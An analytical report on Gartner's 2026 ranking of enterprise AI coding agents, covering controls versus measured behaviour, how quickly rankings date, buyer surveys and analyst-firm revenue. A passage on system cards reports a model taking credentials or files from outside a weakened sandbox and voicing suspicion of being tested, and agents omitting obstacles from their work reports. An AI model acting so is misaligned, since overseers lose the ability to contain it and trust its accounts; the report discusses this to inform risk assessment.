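Vendors' announcements give a good idea of what Gartner credits under governance and security. OpenAI (2026) reports that Gartner highlighted several features of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They include approval gates, which make the agent wait for a person's permission; role-based access, which gives staff different rights according to their jobs; customisable policies; an auditable workspace; and sandboxing, which confines the agent to a closed-off part of the computer.

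Caijing's *Gartner发布企业级AI Coding报告，阿里云入围挑战者象限* (2026), a piece of company publicity, makes similar points about Alibaba's agent, Qoder. Customers can run it on their own machines or in an isolated part of the cloud, and it has more than 150 security and compliance certifications. Such certifications mainly concern how a company runs its systems and protects data.

All of these are controls. They tell the bank what it will be able to do about an agent's actions. Evidence of behaviour would tell the bank what the agent is likely to do, for instance how often it goes looking for a password when it lacks the access it needs. The bank needs both, and a simple formula shows why. If the agent does *N* tasks a year, attempts something harmful in a fraction *r* of them, and the bank's controls stop a fraction *c* of those attempts, then

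expected harmful actions = *N* × *r* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose the bank gives an agent 100,000 tasks a year and its reviewers stop nine out of ten harmful attempts. An agent that makes one such attempt in 10,000 tasks will cause one harmful action a year, while an agent that makes one in 1,000 will cause ten. If both products have the same approval gates, logs and permissions, they deserve the same credit for controls. The reviewers would have to stop 99 of every 100 attempts to get the second agent down to one harmful action a year.

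The vendor can supply the controls, but *c* also depends on the bank. Reviewers get tired, and they cannot check everything closely once agents work overnight or start tasks unprompted. Gartner lists event-triggered agents among the optional features in this market, along with policies that limit how often they run and what they may access. These policies help, but when an agent starts a task on its own, there may be nobody watching.

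The developers publish some evidence about *r* in system cards, which report their own tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Anthropic and OpenAI usually publish one when they release a model. For Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, the tests included a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, did so in 39 per cent.

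Gartner credits a vendor for providing a sandbox, while Anthropic's test measures what a model does when the sandbox has a hole in it. The test result can change a great deal while Gartner's credit stays the same, since the rate it measured fell to about a twelfth between two versions of Anthropic's model. The test is limited because Anthropic ran it on its own product, and because the newer model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

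An approval gate works better when the agent reports its work honestly, and the bank could not learn from a list of features whether an agent does. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the previous model. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A reviewer who relies on the agent's own account may then approve incomplete work. OpenAI says that instructions it added to Codex greatly reduce these omissions.

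These results show what kind of information a buyer could have, and a vendor ranking would include little of it even if every position were right. They don't test whether Gartner judged the products correctly in the spring, because they are for November's models.

Agents' behaviour is also hard to capture in a ranking of vendors because several vendors let the customer choose the model. GitHub offers models from several providers, and Qoder runs on Qwen, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek. An agent's behaviour depends partly on the model and partly on the software around it, so two banks that buy the same product may get agents that behave differently. Gartner counts choice of model in a product's favour and scores it in the companion report. This is reasonable, since choice protects the buyer if a supplier fails, but it also gives the buyer more combinations to test.

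Gartner has good reasons to rate controls. An analyst can confirm in a demonstration that a product has an approval gate, whereas measuring rare misbehaviour takes thousands of runs. Controls also offer some protection against faults that nobody thought to test for, and a published failure rate might be out of date within weeks. But a buyer who reads "governance" among a Leader's strengths should take it to mean that the vendor offers good tools for supervising its agent.

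### Ranking the software that supervises agents

Organisations use a median of 4.8 different coding-agent tools, according to a survey that Gartner's analysts cited in the webinar. A bank with that many tools must manage several sets of logs, permissions and approval rules. Vendors now sell software that brings these together, and Gartner began ranking two kinds of this software in 2026.

AI governance platforms help an organisation keep track of its AI systems and show that they comply with regulations and its own policies. On 17 June, *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™* (Ashoori and Byrd, 2026) announced the result of Gartner's first ranking of these platforms. Ashoori and Byrd say IBM's approach combines governance, risk, compliance and operational oversight and connects them to business outcomes.

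IBM was also a Leader in the first ranking of AI agent management platforms, as Livingston and Ashoori (2026) announced on 2 November in *IBM named a Leader in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™*. They argue that companies need to know more than whether an agent can complete a task, because agents now take actions that directly affect customers and employees. They recommend measuring agents against business outcomes and governing them from the start.

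IBM's announcements stress what it sells, so they are weak evidence of how Gartner weighted its criteria. The rankings are also limited by what they cover. If a bank bought IBM's platform to supervise OpenAI's agent, IBM's position in the rankings would help it judge the supervision but not the agent.

A management platform could still produce evidence of behaviour after the purchase, because it records what agents do. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, a statistical rule of thumb gives about 95 per cent confidence that its true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. If the platform has logged 30,000 tasks without a destructive action, the buyer can be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, provided that the logs would reveal such an action and the next tasks resemble the previous ones. The count starts again with each new model, and vendors update their agents so often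 that many buyers will never collect enough tasks on one version to learn much about rare failures.

### Which other rankings have appeared

Gartner's public schedule, as it stood in July 2026, gives the planned dates for its rankings. Several concern agents or the models behind them.

| Gartner ranking | Planned date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Platforms | 18 June 2026 | Published; IBM a Leader |
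| Conversational AI Platforms | 15 July 2026 | Published; Google a Leader |
| Generative AI Model Providers | 27 August 2026 | No vendor appears to have announced a place |
| Enterprise AI Assistants | 15 September 2026 | Published; Google a Leader |
| AI Agent Management Platforms | 3 November 2026 | Published; IBM a Leader |
| Enterprise AI Coding Agents, next edition | 22 January 2027 | Due |

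By 12 September, The CODEW's *Daily News Coverage* (2026) had reported Google's place in the ranking of assistants. Outside Gartner, IDC's 2026 assessment of agentic contact-centre platforms ranks vendors of customer-service agents.

The ranking of generative AI model providers would be the most relevant to how agents behave, because an agent's behaviour depends largely on its model. Until Gartner publishes it, the nearest substitute is the Emerging Market Quadrant, a lighter chart based on less evidence, that accompanied Gartner's *Innovation Guide for Generative AI Model Providers* (2025). The chart, which OpenAI reproduces, plots 21 vendors by their features and future potential. Eight are Emerging Leaders: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, AWS, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Writer. That is more than a third of the vendors, so the category doesn't narrow a bank's choice much. The chart also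 marks which vendors completed Gartner's survey themselves and for which ones Gartner completed it.

In the same guide, Gartner noted that companies were releasing new models every week. At that pace, information can become outdated within a year, which is also a problem for the coding-agent chart.

### How quickly the chart goes out of date

A feature had to be generally available by 2 March to qualify for the 2026 ranking, according to Video Highlight's summary of the webinar. No other source gives the date, but it fits OpenAI's announcement on 22 May, two days after the ranking was published. OpenAI said it had significantly improved Codex since Gartner's evaluation, with a new model and better use of tools.

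If the date is right, the products Gartner assessed will be almost 11 months old when the next edition is due on 22 January 2027. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the time horizon of AI agents was doubling about every 3.6 months. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so the measure suits coding agents well. After *t* months the horizon should grow by a factor of 2^(*t* ÷ 3.6).

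| Date | Months since 2 March 2026 | Implied growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2026, publication | 2.6 | 1.6 times |
| 5 December 2026 | 9.1 | 5.8 times |
| 22 January 2027, next edition due | 10.7 | 7.9 times |

So a bank that consults the chart just before it is replaced will see products from a time when the best agents could handle tasks about an eighth as long as the best agents can by then. This rough estimate assumes that METR's rate held throughout the period and that the ranked products kept up with the best models.

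An eightfold improvement won't change the order of the vendors if they all improve at the same rate. Vendors that sell other companies' models may improve together, because they can all adopt a new model soon after it comes out. The chart also measures things that change slowly, such as a vendor's support staff or its experience of selling to governments.

The parts of a ranking that concern an agent's behaviour go out of date fastest. A new model may be more or less careful than the old one. An agent that can work for a day without help also takes many more steps between human checks, so an approval process that was adequate for its tasks in March may be inadequate by December. Gartner plans to publish the next edition eight months after the last, instead of the usual year. This will narrow the gap between the chart and current products but not close it, because the products were already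 two and a half months old when the last chart appeared.

### Gartner's own warnings

Gartner has been warning buyers about agents since before it ranked them. In a June 2025 press release, it predicted that organisations would cancel more than 40 per cent of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. It also warned of "agent washing", in which vendors relabel chatbots, assistants and older automation software as agents. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agents actually did.

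The coding-agent ranking offers some protection against relabelling, which is common in this market. A product had to carry out multi-step tasks and check its own work, and these features had to be on general sale, so a vendor could not qualify by renaming a chatbot. The bank can be reasonably sure that all twelve vendors sell real agents.

The warnings in Gartner's ranking mostly concern how well the vendors suit large customers. When Gartner published the ranking, its analyst Philip Walsh said that competition was shifting from the most "magical" developer experience to "operational excellence, commercial maturity, and enterprise readiness". Gartner's page for its webinar *2026 Magic Quadrant for Enterprise AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists governance, pricing, support, deployment and integration among the factors that affect a vendor's position. A Leader can therefore have a notable weakness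 in one of these areas, as Anthropic apparently did.

Gartner is more direct about whether a company should buy coding agents at all. It advises organisations to evaluate them only if they can give the agents good information about their code, apply strict access controls at each stage of development, and check the output automatically at scale. Otherwise, the agents may cause more rework and security risk than they are worth. A bank that met none of these conditions would do badly with any of the four Leaders, and positions on the chart do not reflect whether a buyer meets them.

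Gartner expects agents that work in the background to raise the productivity of software teams by 30 to 50 per cent by 2028. Saran (2026) reported in Computer Weekly that Gartner also expects AI coding to cost more than the average developer's salary by then, as agents use more computing and vendors charge for it. Engineering leaders currently report an average productivity gain of 19.3 per cent, but they chose the tools and may well overstate the benefit.

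On 12 June, Anthropic disabled access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in response to a US government directive it said it had received. Fable 5 had been available for three days. On 15 June, 26 days after the ranking, *First Take* (2026), by Mesaglio, D'Hoinne and colleagues at Gartner, called this the first time a government had stepped in to block access to a live model. It advised companies to keep their most important AI work from depending on any one model or supplier, and to tell staff that a government directive, not a vendor failure, had caused the loss of access.

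Nobody could reasonably have expected the May ranking to predict this, and the immediate harm was small because Anthropic's other models remained available. But in the note, Mesaglio and colleagues advise customers not to rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to another of its models, and to pause any work that cannot tolerate "changed safety behavior". This advice bears on what the ranking measures because they assume that one vendor's models can differ in how safely they behave, and that the difference may be large enough to justify stopping work.

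They also point out that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 required customers' data to be stored for 30 days, overriding earlier agreements to store none. A company that had picked its vendor partly for its data protection would have found different terms on the newest models. Controls can also change between editions of a ranking, so a buyer has to read the contract to know the current ones.

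## How a ranking affects what a company buys

A few people at the bank use the ranking early on, and everyone after them works from their choices. The ranking can therefore affect the purchase even though few people will read the whole coding-agent report and whoever signs the contract may never see the chart.

### From the chart to the contract

The bank may well get the ranking from a vendor. Gartner sells vendors the right to distribute a report that includes them, and Andes points out that buyers can download the Magic Quadrant for IT service management software free from most of the vendors on it, including his employer. A vendor with a good position has more reason to pay for this. But a full reprint covers every vendor in the ranking, so a bank that gets its copy from OpenAI can also read Gartner's assessment of OpenAI's rivals.

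The bank then draws up a shortlist. Influencer Relations' *Equipping Sales for the MQ Effect*, which advises vendors' sales teams, describes the Magic Quadrant as making some vendors prime candidates while "denying other vendors even a chance to bid". Demand Gen Report's *TrustRadius* (2026) reports that 83 per cent of buyers surveyed by TrustRadius, a software review site, shortlisted three products or fewer. Gartner's Leaders quadrant for coding agents contains four vendors, so a bank that starts there and wants three must drop a Leader before considering any other vendor.

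For a large purchase, the bank may invite tenders and publish the criteria on which it will score them. Gartner can influence these criteria even if nobody mentions the Magic Quadrant. During their fieldwork, Pollock and Williams heard a senior Gartner analyst tell an audience of IT staff that a vendor's vision and ability to execute should make up "about half of what your criteria should be". A buyer who followed this advice would score bidders partly on the Magic Quadrant's two axes, and Gartner's research would be the obvious place to find those scores.

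A bad review can also end a bid. Pollock's *Why IT Vendors Should Take Industry Analysts (More) Seriously* describes a buyer who rejected a newcomer's apparently novel product from a major procurement contest because of a critical analyst review. Pollock found that analysts penalised products that did not fit their standard definitions. They also sometimes split a market in two because a single chart can show only so many vendors, so the rivals a vendor is compared with may depend partly on how many fit on one chart.

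A client can also ask an analyst directly. Everything-PR's *Analyst Relations in the AI Era* (2026) describes how, five years earlier, a marketing executive who needed new software would call her Gartner analyst, get a list suited to her company and build the whole evaluation around it. If the bank tells its analyst that it wants agents to work overnight unsupervised, the analyst can steer it away from a vendor that the chart ranks as a Leader but that is weak at this. But nobody outside the call can check the advice.

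Finally, the people who chose the agent have to persuade others at the bank. For its *2026 Buyer Behavior Report*, the review site G2 surveyed 1,038 people who make or influence software purchases. Nearly half said their chief financial officer had reversed an approved purchase in the past year. The IT security review was the most common cause of delay after choosing a vendor, and half of the buyers at larger companies named it. Buyers who had been through a veto put more weight on evidence from customers and other third parties.

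A purchasing manager can use a Leader position in a Gartner ranking to show that a choice was reasonable without having to show that it was the best. The position also offers some protection if the purchase goes badly. But a risk committee may take it as evidence that the agent behaves safely, when Gartner mostly credits the controls around the agent. Andes says that every year he sees buying committees make a similar leap and assume that a Leader must have the best product.

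### One manager's dealings with Gartner

The closest study of how a ranking affects the people who use it is still Pollock and Williams's from 2009. Neil Pollock went to industry events and informally questioned analysts, vendors and buyers. The researchers also interviewed vendors and IT staff and read Gartner's documents. An IT manager they call Sergio gave them access to his email account for a year, including his exchanges with his software supplier and Gartner. They could therefore follow one Magic Quadrant through hundreds of messages.

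Sergio's organisation had already chosen SoftCo (another pseudonym), which was building its customer relationship management system. SoftCo had a poor position on the Magic Quadrant for that sector because Gartner doubted its ability to execute. Sergio feared that a bad rating would make it harder for the SoftCo team serving his sector to get funding for further development, which would leave him with a neglected product.

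Gartner was watching how well SoftCo delivered at three customers, including Sergio's organisation. Sergio kept reminding SoftCo of Gartner's influence in the sector. SoftCo put highly capable staff on the project, and Sergio thought this was partly because Gartner was watching.

Serious problems appeared just before the launch, and some of Sergio's staff asked him to postpone it. He resisted, telling them that Gartner was "watching closely". He had to postpone anyway, but the system still had many problems when it went live on the new date, and his organisation had to shut it down for several days. He told Gartner's analyst about the postponement but left out the chaos and wrote that the project was going "really well".

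Sergio defended SoftCo at a conference but did not persuade the analyst, who replied that SoftCo had perhaps 20 or 25 people working on software for the sector, while even the smallest American competitors had 50 or 60. On the next chart, SoftCo had moved up very slightly but had not overtaken anyone.

### Why buyers use a chart they doubt

Sergio did not fully trust the ranking he was working hard to improve. He warned SoftCo that IT directors across the sector would know Gartner's comments, "though whether we would agree with them is something else". Pollock and Williams found the same attitude among other buyers. It is puzzling at first, because people do not usually work hard to improve an assessment they doubt.

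Sergio's emails suggest that he did not need to believe the chart himself if he expected other people to act on it. Likewise, a manager at the bank who thinks Ability to Execute means very little still has a reason to prefer a Leader if she expects Leaders to win more customers, because those customers will pay for the support and development she needs in the third year of her contract. In principle, buyers could keep preferring Leaders even if every one of them privately doubted the chart, as long as each expected the others to follow it.

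Pollock and Williams do not think the Magic Quadrant is arbitrary. The analyst in their story had evidence for his view and defended it well. Many buyers may regard the chart as flawed but better than nothing, which is a coherent position.

Their own explanation uses the idea of performativity. The philosopher J. L. Austin called a statement performative if making it does something beyond describing the world, as when someone makes a promise by saying "I promise". The sociologist Michel Callon extended the idea to economics, arguing that theories of markets help to create the markets they describe. Applied to analysts, the idea means that a ranking changes the vendors and buyers it is about. For example, Gartner set out to observe how well SoftCo delivered, and SoftCo seems to have put better staff on the project because Gartner was observing.

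This makes it hard to tell whether a ranking was right. If Gartner's Leaders do well over the next five years, Gartner may have recognised the strongest companies, or buyers may have made them strong by following the chart. But a ranking can be performative without coming true. SoftCo and Sergio both changed their behaviour, while Gartner's opinion and SoftCo's position hardly changed.

The study shows in unusual detail how a ranking can affect people who do not quite believe it. It does not show that a ranking determines which vendor a company picks, because Sergio had bought from SoftCo before the events it describes. It follows only one manager in one market, so it provides little evidence of how often rankings affect people in this way.

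### What buyers say in surveys

Surveys cover many more buyers, but their results conflict. CDP Institute's *Just 14% of B2B Tech Buyers Use Analyst Reports* (2025) reported that the share of technology buyers who consult analyst reports had fallen from 35 to 14 per cent in three years, based on TrustRadius data. The share was 13 per cent in January 2026, and HG Insights (2026), which owns TrustRadius, puts the drop since 2022 at 63 per cent. Almost all of that drop had happened by the 2025 survey.

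G2's *The Answer Economy* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey that asked buyers what influences their shortlists. AI chatbots were named by 54 per cent, review sites by 43 per cent, market research by 36 per cent and peers by 33 per cent. G2 Digital Markets' *The State of Software Buying in 2026* reprints these answers but labels the market research option "research analyst firms".

Forrester, which sells analyst reports, found in its 2025 buyer survey that analyst reports and social media were among the content buyers most often call meaningful. Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying* draws on nearly 18,000 buyers, far more than the other surveys. Gartner (2026) surveyed 646 business buyers in August and September 2025. Buyers used seven sources of information on average, according to Gartner (2026) results that appear to come from the same survey.

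| Survey | Buyers surveyed | Share using AI | What it found about other sources | What the firm sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG Insights, for TrustRadius, January 2026 | 1,862 | 63% used AI during the purchase | 13% used analyst reports | Software reviews and market data |
| G2, March 2026 | 1,076 | 71% rely on chatbots for software research | Analyst firms influence the shortlists of 36% | Software reviews |
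| Forrester, 2025 | Nearly 18,000 | 94% used AI in buying | Analyst reports among the content most often called meaningful | Analyst research |
| Gartner, August to September 2025 | 646 | 45% used generative AI | 69% check what AI tells them with sales staff | Analyst research and advice, including to sales teams |

The figures in the AI use column vary with the question and the sample, from 45 to 94 per cent of buyers in surveys taken within about a year of one another. G2's own surveys differ too. In March, 54 per cent of the buyers it surveyed named chatbots as an influence on their shortlists, but in June only 37 per cent did, slightly fewer than named review sites. With about 1,000 people in each survey, chance would usually account for only roughly three points either way. Buyers are unlikely to have lost interest in chatbots that fast, so G2 probably asked the question differently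 or reached different people.

Each firm also has a commercial interest in the subject. The review sites find that buyers trust reviews, Forrester finds that buyers value analysts, and Gartner's research for sales teams finds that buyers still need salespeople. The figures may still be accurate, but they are most credible where they go against the interest of the firm that collected them. G2, a review site, found that over a third of buyers let analyst firms influence their shortlists, which is fairly good evidence by this standard.

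TrustRadius's 13 per cent and G2's 36 per cent may both be right. TrustRadius counted people who used analyst reports to make a purchase decision, while G2 asked what influences the decision to add a vendor to a shortlist. Someone who saw "named a Leader" on a vendor's website might mention analysts to G2 but not to TrustRadius.

The surveys also count buyers, not how much they spend. Suppose that 13 purchases in 100 involve an analyst report and average $1 million, and that the other 87 average $50,000. Analyst reports would then play a part in $13 million of the $17.35 million spent, or about three-quarters. These dollar amounts are invented, but large companies are the most likely to pay for analyst research, so a small share of buyers could account for a large share of spending.

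Surveys of this kind can't show what buyers would have done without the rankings. Buyers are often unsure what influenced them, and some never learn that a ranking did, because the colleague who gave them the names of three vendors had read it first.

### Sales and share prices

A better measure would be what happens to vendors after Gartner ranks them, but no study of the effect on sales or share prices appears to exist. Such a study would be hard to do well because a vendor's sales record counts towards Ability to Execute. Vendors that are already growing therefore tend to rank higher, and in a simple comparison their earlier growth would look like an effect of the ranking.

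A researcher could test whether a ranking affects sales by comparing vendors just above and just below an inclusion threshold, such as the $25 million in revenue that Gartner used for coding agents. Vendors with $24 million and $26 million should be much alike, so a gap in sales that opened between them after publication would be good evidence of an effect. One market would have too few vendors, so the study would have to pool many rankings and exclude vendors that qualified in some other way. Share prices would be less useful, because coding agents are a tiny part of a company like Google or Amazon, and because vendors see their positions before the public does.

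For now, claims that a Magic Quadrant determines whether a vendor succeeds or fails rest on what vendors, buyers and consultants say. Many of them are in a good position to know, but some make their living by helping vendors do well in the rankings.

### Asking an AI assistant

Buyers increasingly put their first question to an AI assistant. In Forrester's *B2B Buyers Make Zero-Click Number One*, buyers named generative AI or conversational search as an important source of information twice as often as any other source. In G2's March survey, 64 per cent of buyers found inaccuracies in the assistants' answers at least a few times a month. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that in Forrester's survey 36 per cent felt more confident in their decision because of generative AI and 20 per cent felt less confident. It also reports that buyers check the answers with peers, vendors, outside experts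 and analysts. Some buyers therefore now use analysts to check a list of vendors rather than to supply it.

Analysts' opinions can also reach buyers through AI assistants. Everything-PR argues that assistants pick up analyst research second-hand, from press articles, regulatory filings and vendors' pages announcing that they are Leaders, because the research itself is behind a paywall. This is plausible. EMARKETER's *Chatbots guide B2B software research, raising the stakes for brand visibility* cites a finding by Yext, a marketing software company, that 86 per cent of the citations in AI answers come from sources that brands own or can strongly influence, such as their websites and reviews.

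A ranking loses most of its usefulness when a buyer learns of it from an AI assistant that relies on vendors' announcements. If a bank asks which coding agents suit a large company, the assistant may find the announcements of the four Leaders but not Gartner's cautions about them. It may also find older announcements in which AWS and Google call themselves Leaders in AI code assistants, and miss that both have since become Challengers. G2 says buyers find it reassuring when several chatbots describe a vendor in the same way, but their agreement adds very little evidence if they have all read the same press release.

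For this purchase, the companies that make the assistants also have a stake in the answer. ChatGPT was the most widely used chatbot in G2's survey, ahead of Gemini, Copilot and Claude. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which make three of the four, are on Gartner's chart, and Microsoft, which makes Copilot, owns GitHub. This does not show that the assistants favour their makers' products, but the bank would be wise to put the same question to several of them.

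It is unclear how closely assistants follow any outside ranking. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) measured how often language models recommended each of ten brands in five industries. The most recommended brand was also the largest in only two of the five. The study did not look at analyst rankings. An inexpensive way to test their effect would be to ask assistants to recommend coding agents every day for a month before and after the next Magic Quadrant appears, and check whether vendors that change quadrant are recommended more or less often.

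G2 reports that chatbots led 69 per cent of buyers to choose a different vendor from the one they expected. The figure combines 33 per cent who chose a vendor new to them with 36 per cent who chose a familiar one after a chatbot influenced them. EMARKETER wrongly summarises this as two-thirds buying from a vendor they had not heard of, which is twice the share G2 found.

### Trials, peers and existing suppliers

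There is a good case that rankings matter less for agents than for the software Pollock and Williams studied. Buyers in the TrustRadius (2026) survey most commonly consulted their own prior experience (53 per cent), product demonstrations (47), user reviews (45), vendors' websites (42) and free trials (36). In an August 2025 survey of 3,385 buyers by G2 Digital Markets, half said a trial had been decisive, and 35 per cent said the same of a sales presentation. Forrester found that 78 per cent of buyers spending $10 million or more also try the product first.

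Coding agents suit this way of buying, and many programmers at the bank will already have opinions about several. The bank may also already have a contract with GitHub, in which case adding GitHub's agent would take less paperwork than adding a new supplier. Since organisations typically use several coding agents, the bank does not have to choose only one.

Contracts are also getting shorter. In G2's June survey, 70 per cent of buyers said the pace of AI innovation was pushing them towards shorter terms, and 29 per cent wanted less than a year. The Magic Quadrant is most useful for judging whether a vendor will still be a good supplier in several years, which matters less to a buyer who can leave after ten months.

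These are strong points, but they mostly concern how buyers choose among the products they try. A vendor's chance of winning a contract is roughly

chance of being tried × chance of winning once tried.

Suppose a vendor wins 30 per cent of the trials it enters. If a Leader position raises its chance of being tried from 20 to 40 per cent, its chance of a contract doubles, from 6 to 12 per cent. Every buyer could truthfully say that the trial decided its choice, even though the ranking doubled the vendor's sales. So we can learn little about the influence of rankings from the importance of trials unless we also know how buyers decide what to try.

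A ranking's influence probably differs between organisations. Programmers who have been using an agent on their own initiative will propose it for a trial however Gartner ranks it. The ranking is much more useful to a company that buys centrally, has no strong internal preference and must justify its list of vendors to a regulator.

### How strong is the evidence for agents?

There is little direct evidence of how rankings affect purchases of AI agents. The 2009 study concerned software that organisations took many months to install. The Forrester, Gartner and TrustRadius surveys, and G2's from March, all came before Gartner published the coding-agent ranking in May 2026. G2's June survey came later but covered software in general. In the TrustRadius survey, 59 per cent of purchases were AI tools or tools with AI features, a category that could include an accounting package with a chatbot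 added. Forrester has studied how buying differs for products with generative AI, but those reports are available only to its clients.

The older evidence partly applies to agents, because buyers still have the same reasons to use a chart they doubt. A bank, for example, still has to cut twelve vendors to three and defend the choice to people who have not tried any of them. It is reasonable to expect the coding-agent ranking to have a moderate effect on which agents large organisations try and a smaller one on which they keep. The best test would be to compare the shortlists of organisations that bought agents in the months before and after May 2026, to see whether the vendors Gartner moved up appeared more often afterwards.

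## Who pays the analyst firms, and whether payment improves a position

Vendors have a good reason to pay for a better position in analyst rankings if it makes large companies more likely to try their agents. Gartner, Forrester and IDC all take money from companies they rank, and critics have long accused them of pay-to-play, meaning that vendors who pay are more likely to be included or get a better position.

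### What the firms earn

Gartner and Forrester are listed companies and publish their accounts. Both earn most of their money from subscriptions.

| | Gartner, 2025 | Gartner, July to September 2026 | Forrester, 2025 | Forrester, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research subscriptions | $5,073m (78%) | $1,290m (86%) | $295.6m (74%) | $71.7m (72%) |
| Conferences and events | $645m (10%) | $86m (6%) | $13.1m (3%) | $8.5m (8%) |
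| Consulting | $552m (8%) | $126m (8%) | $88.2m (22%) | $20.0m (20%) |
| Other | $227m (3%) | None | None | None |

Gartner's figures for 2025 come from its annual report, and Griffin (2026) reported the later quarter for the investment site Ticker Report. Forrester's annual figures come from Daily Research News, a trade outlet, and its quarterly figures from Quartr's *Forrester Research (FORR) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). A single quarter is a poor guide to conference income, because Gartner earned $244 million from conferences between April and June 2026 and only $86 million in the next three months.

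The "Other" row is Digital Markets, a group of software review sites that included Capterra. Vendors paid these sites for clicks and sales leads, so this was the part of Gartner that most plainly depended on vendors. Gartner sold it in February 2026 for about $105 million (Gartner, 2026).

Gartner has about 16 times Forrester's revenue, and its subscription business is growing while Forrester's is shrinking. Both companies track contract value, the annual value of their current subscriptions. Gartner's grew by 2.5 per cent in the year to September 2026, to $5.3 billion. Forrester's fell by 6 per cent during 2025, to $292.4 million (Forrester, 2026), and was down to $283.2 million by the end of June 2026 (Forrester, 2026). Forrester has also been cutting staff and closing offices.

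IDC is privately held and publishes no accounts, so its income from vendors is unknown. Blackstone's 2021 purchase of IDC's parent company, IDG, valued the whole group at $1.3 billion, but that included technology magazines. Vendors may well account for a larger share of IDC's revenue than of Gartner's, because IDC built its business selling them market data.

Vendors buy reprints of analyst reports to hand out, but the revenue from these sales is hard to find even in the published accounts. Gartner breaks its revenue down by region and by whether it earns the money gradually or all at once, but it doesn't list reprints separately in either breakdown.

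Vendors also pay analyst firms for commissioned studies. For a Forrester Total Economic Impact study, a vendor pays Forrester's consultants to interview some of its customers and estimate the financial return on buying its product. The vendor supplies the customers' names and comments on drafts, while Forrester keeps editorial control. IDC also writes white papers sponsored by vendors. These documents normally include the sponsor's name, so a careful reader can discount them. However, a bank might still receive a ranking and a commissioned study from the same firm in one email.

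### How much comes from vendors

A Gartner analyst once said that about 80 per cent of the firm's income came from technology buyers. Vendors made up a little under a quarter of contract value in 2024, so the old figure was close but slightly in Gartner's favour.

Gartner's more recent filings divide contract value between two sales groups and don't separate technology vendors from users. Global Technology Sales, which covers both "users and providers of technology", had contracts worth $4.0 billion a year in June 2026, and Global Business Sales, which serves departments such as human resources and legal, had $1.3 billion, according to Gartner (2026). If vendors still account for nearly a quarter of the total, they make up almost a third of Global Technology Sales.

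Gartner clearly tracks the vendors' share, because it discusses that share with investors. In spring 2025 it told them that contract value with vendors had improved for four quarters in a row. A year later it reported growth of more than 3 per cent with vendors, excluding federal government business, according to a summary on index.vn. Gartner tells investors the growth rate of this income more often than its size.

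Contract value also leaves out most of what vendors might spend on conferences and consulting, but their share of Gartner's total revenue can still be roughly estimated. Suppose vendors paid 24 per cent of the $5,073 million in subscriptions in 2025, or about $1,218 million. If they paid for nothing else, their share of Gartner's $6,497 million total revenue was 19 per cent. If they also paid for every conference, every consulting project and all of Digital Markets, it was 41 per cent. The share is probably nearer the lower end, since consulting mostly serves companies that use technology. If vendors paid for half of the conferences, all of Digital Markets and none of the consulting, their share was 27 per cent.

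Forrester's quarterly results break down revenue by type of product, but not by whether it comes from buyers or vendors. Consulting, which includes the commissioned studies, is a much larger share of Forrester's business than of Gartner's.

The influence of payment on a particular ranking depends on how much one vendor pays and whether anybody at Gartner would act differently to keep it. The total share that vendors pay matters less, because they won't all leave at once. Losing one client now costs Gartner more, on average, than it used to. Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, the number of organisations subscribing to Gartner fell from 15,200 to 13,300, while contract value rose from $4,399 million to $5,155 million. The average subscriber's annual bill therefore rose 34 per cent, from about $289,000 to $388,000.

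Gartner has some short-term protection from vendors that dislike their positions. More than three-quarters of its subscription contracts last for several years, and it bills in advance, so a vendor usually cannot withdraw its money right away, though it can refuse to renew.

### Selling positions

People who call the rankings pay-to-play can mean different things. The crudest charge is that a vendor can buy a position, for example by agreeing to a larger contract in return for a place among the Leaders. Another is that a vendor can buy access to analysts, which helps it do better in an honest assessment. A third is that, without any bargain, the firm rates its biggest clients leniently because it wants to keep them. The evidence against the first charge is fairly good, but it does little to rule out the other two.

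Selling positions would be bad business for Gartner. Buyers pay it roughly $3.9 billion a year, mostly because they think its advice is honest. Suppose a vendor offered an extra $1 million a year to become a Leader, and exposure of the deal would cost Gartner 1 per cent of its income from buyers, or $39 million a year, which seems a low estimate. The offer would be worth taking only if the chance of exposure were below about one in 39. But several people would have to know about the deal, including the analyst, a salesperson and probably some reviewers, and any of them might later leave on bad terms.

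The temptation would fall on individual salespeople rather than the company as a whole, because a salesperson with a quota gains directly when a vendor signs a larger contract. Gartner has many salespeople. Between April and June 2026, it spent $765 million on selling and administration, compared with $487 million on the services themselves. At the end of 2025, it had about 20,200 employees, including just over 2,400 experts who produce and deliver the research.

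Gartner's main safeguard is to keep these two groups apart. It says its research organisation works without influence from any third party. Its analysts do not earn commission on sales to the vendors they cover, and they may not own shares in those vendors. It also helps that a vendor does not have to be a client to appear on a chart, check the draft for errors or complain.

These arrangements leave room for a misunderstanding that could explain some vendors' stories. A salesperson might hint that a bigger contract would help with the next Magic Quadrant without the analyst ever hearing about it. The vendor could then sincerely report that Gartner had tried to sell it a position. Such a report is good evidence of Gartner's sales practices but weak evidence of how its analysts rank vendors.

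The same caution applies to shared directors. Karen Dykstra, Gartner's lead independent director, joined the board of the software company Atlassian in 2025. In May 2026 Gartner placed Atlassian among the Niche Players for coding agents, the lowest of the four quadrants. One case can't establish much, but this one is evidence against the idea that a shared director brings a good position.

### The ombuds office and the Rubrik complaint

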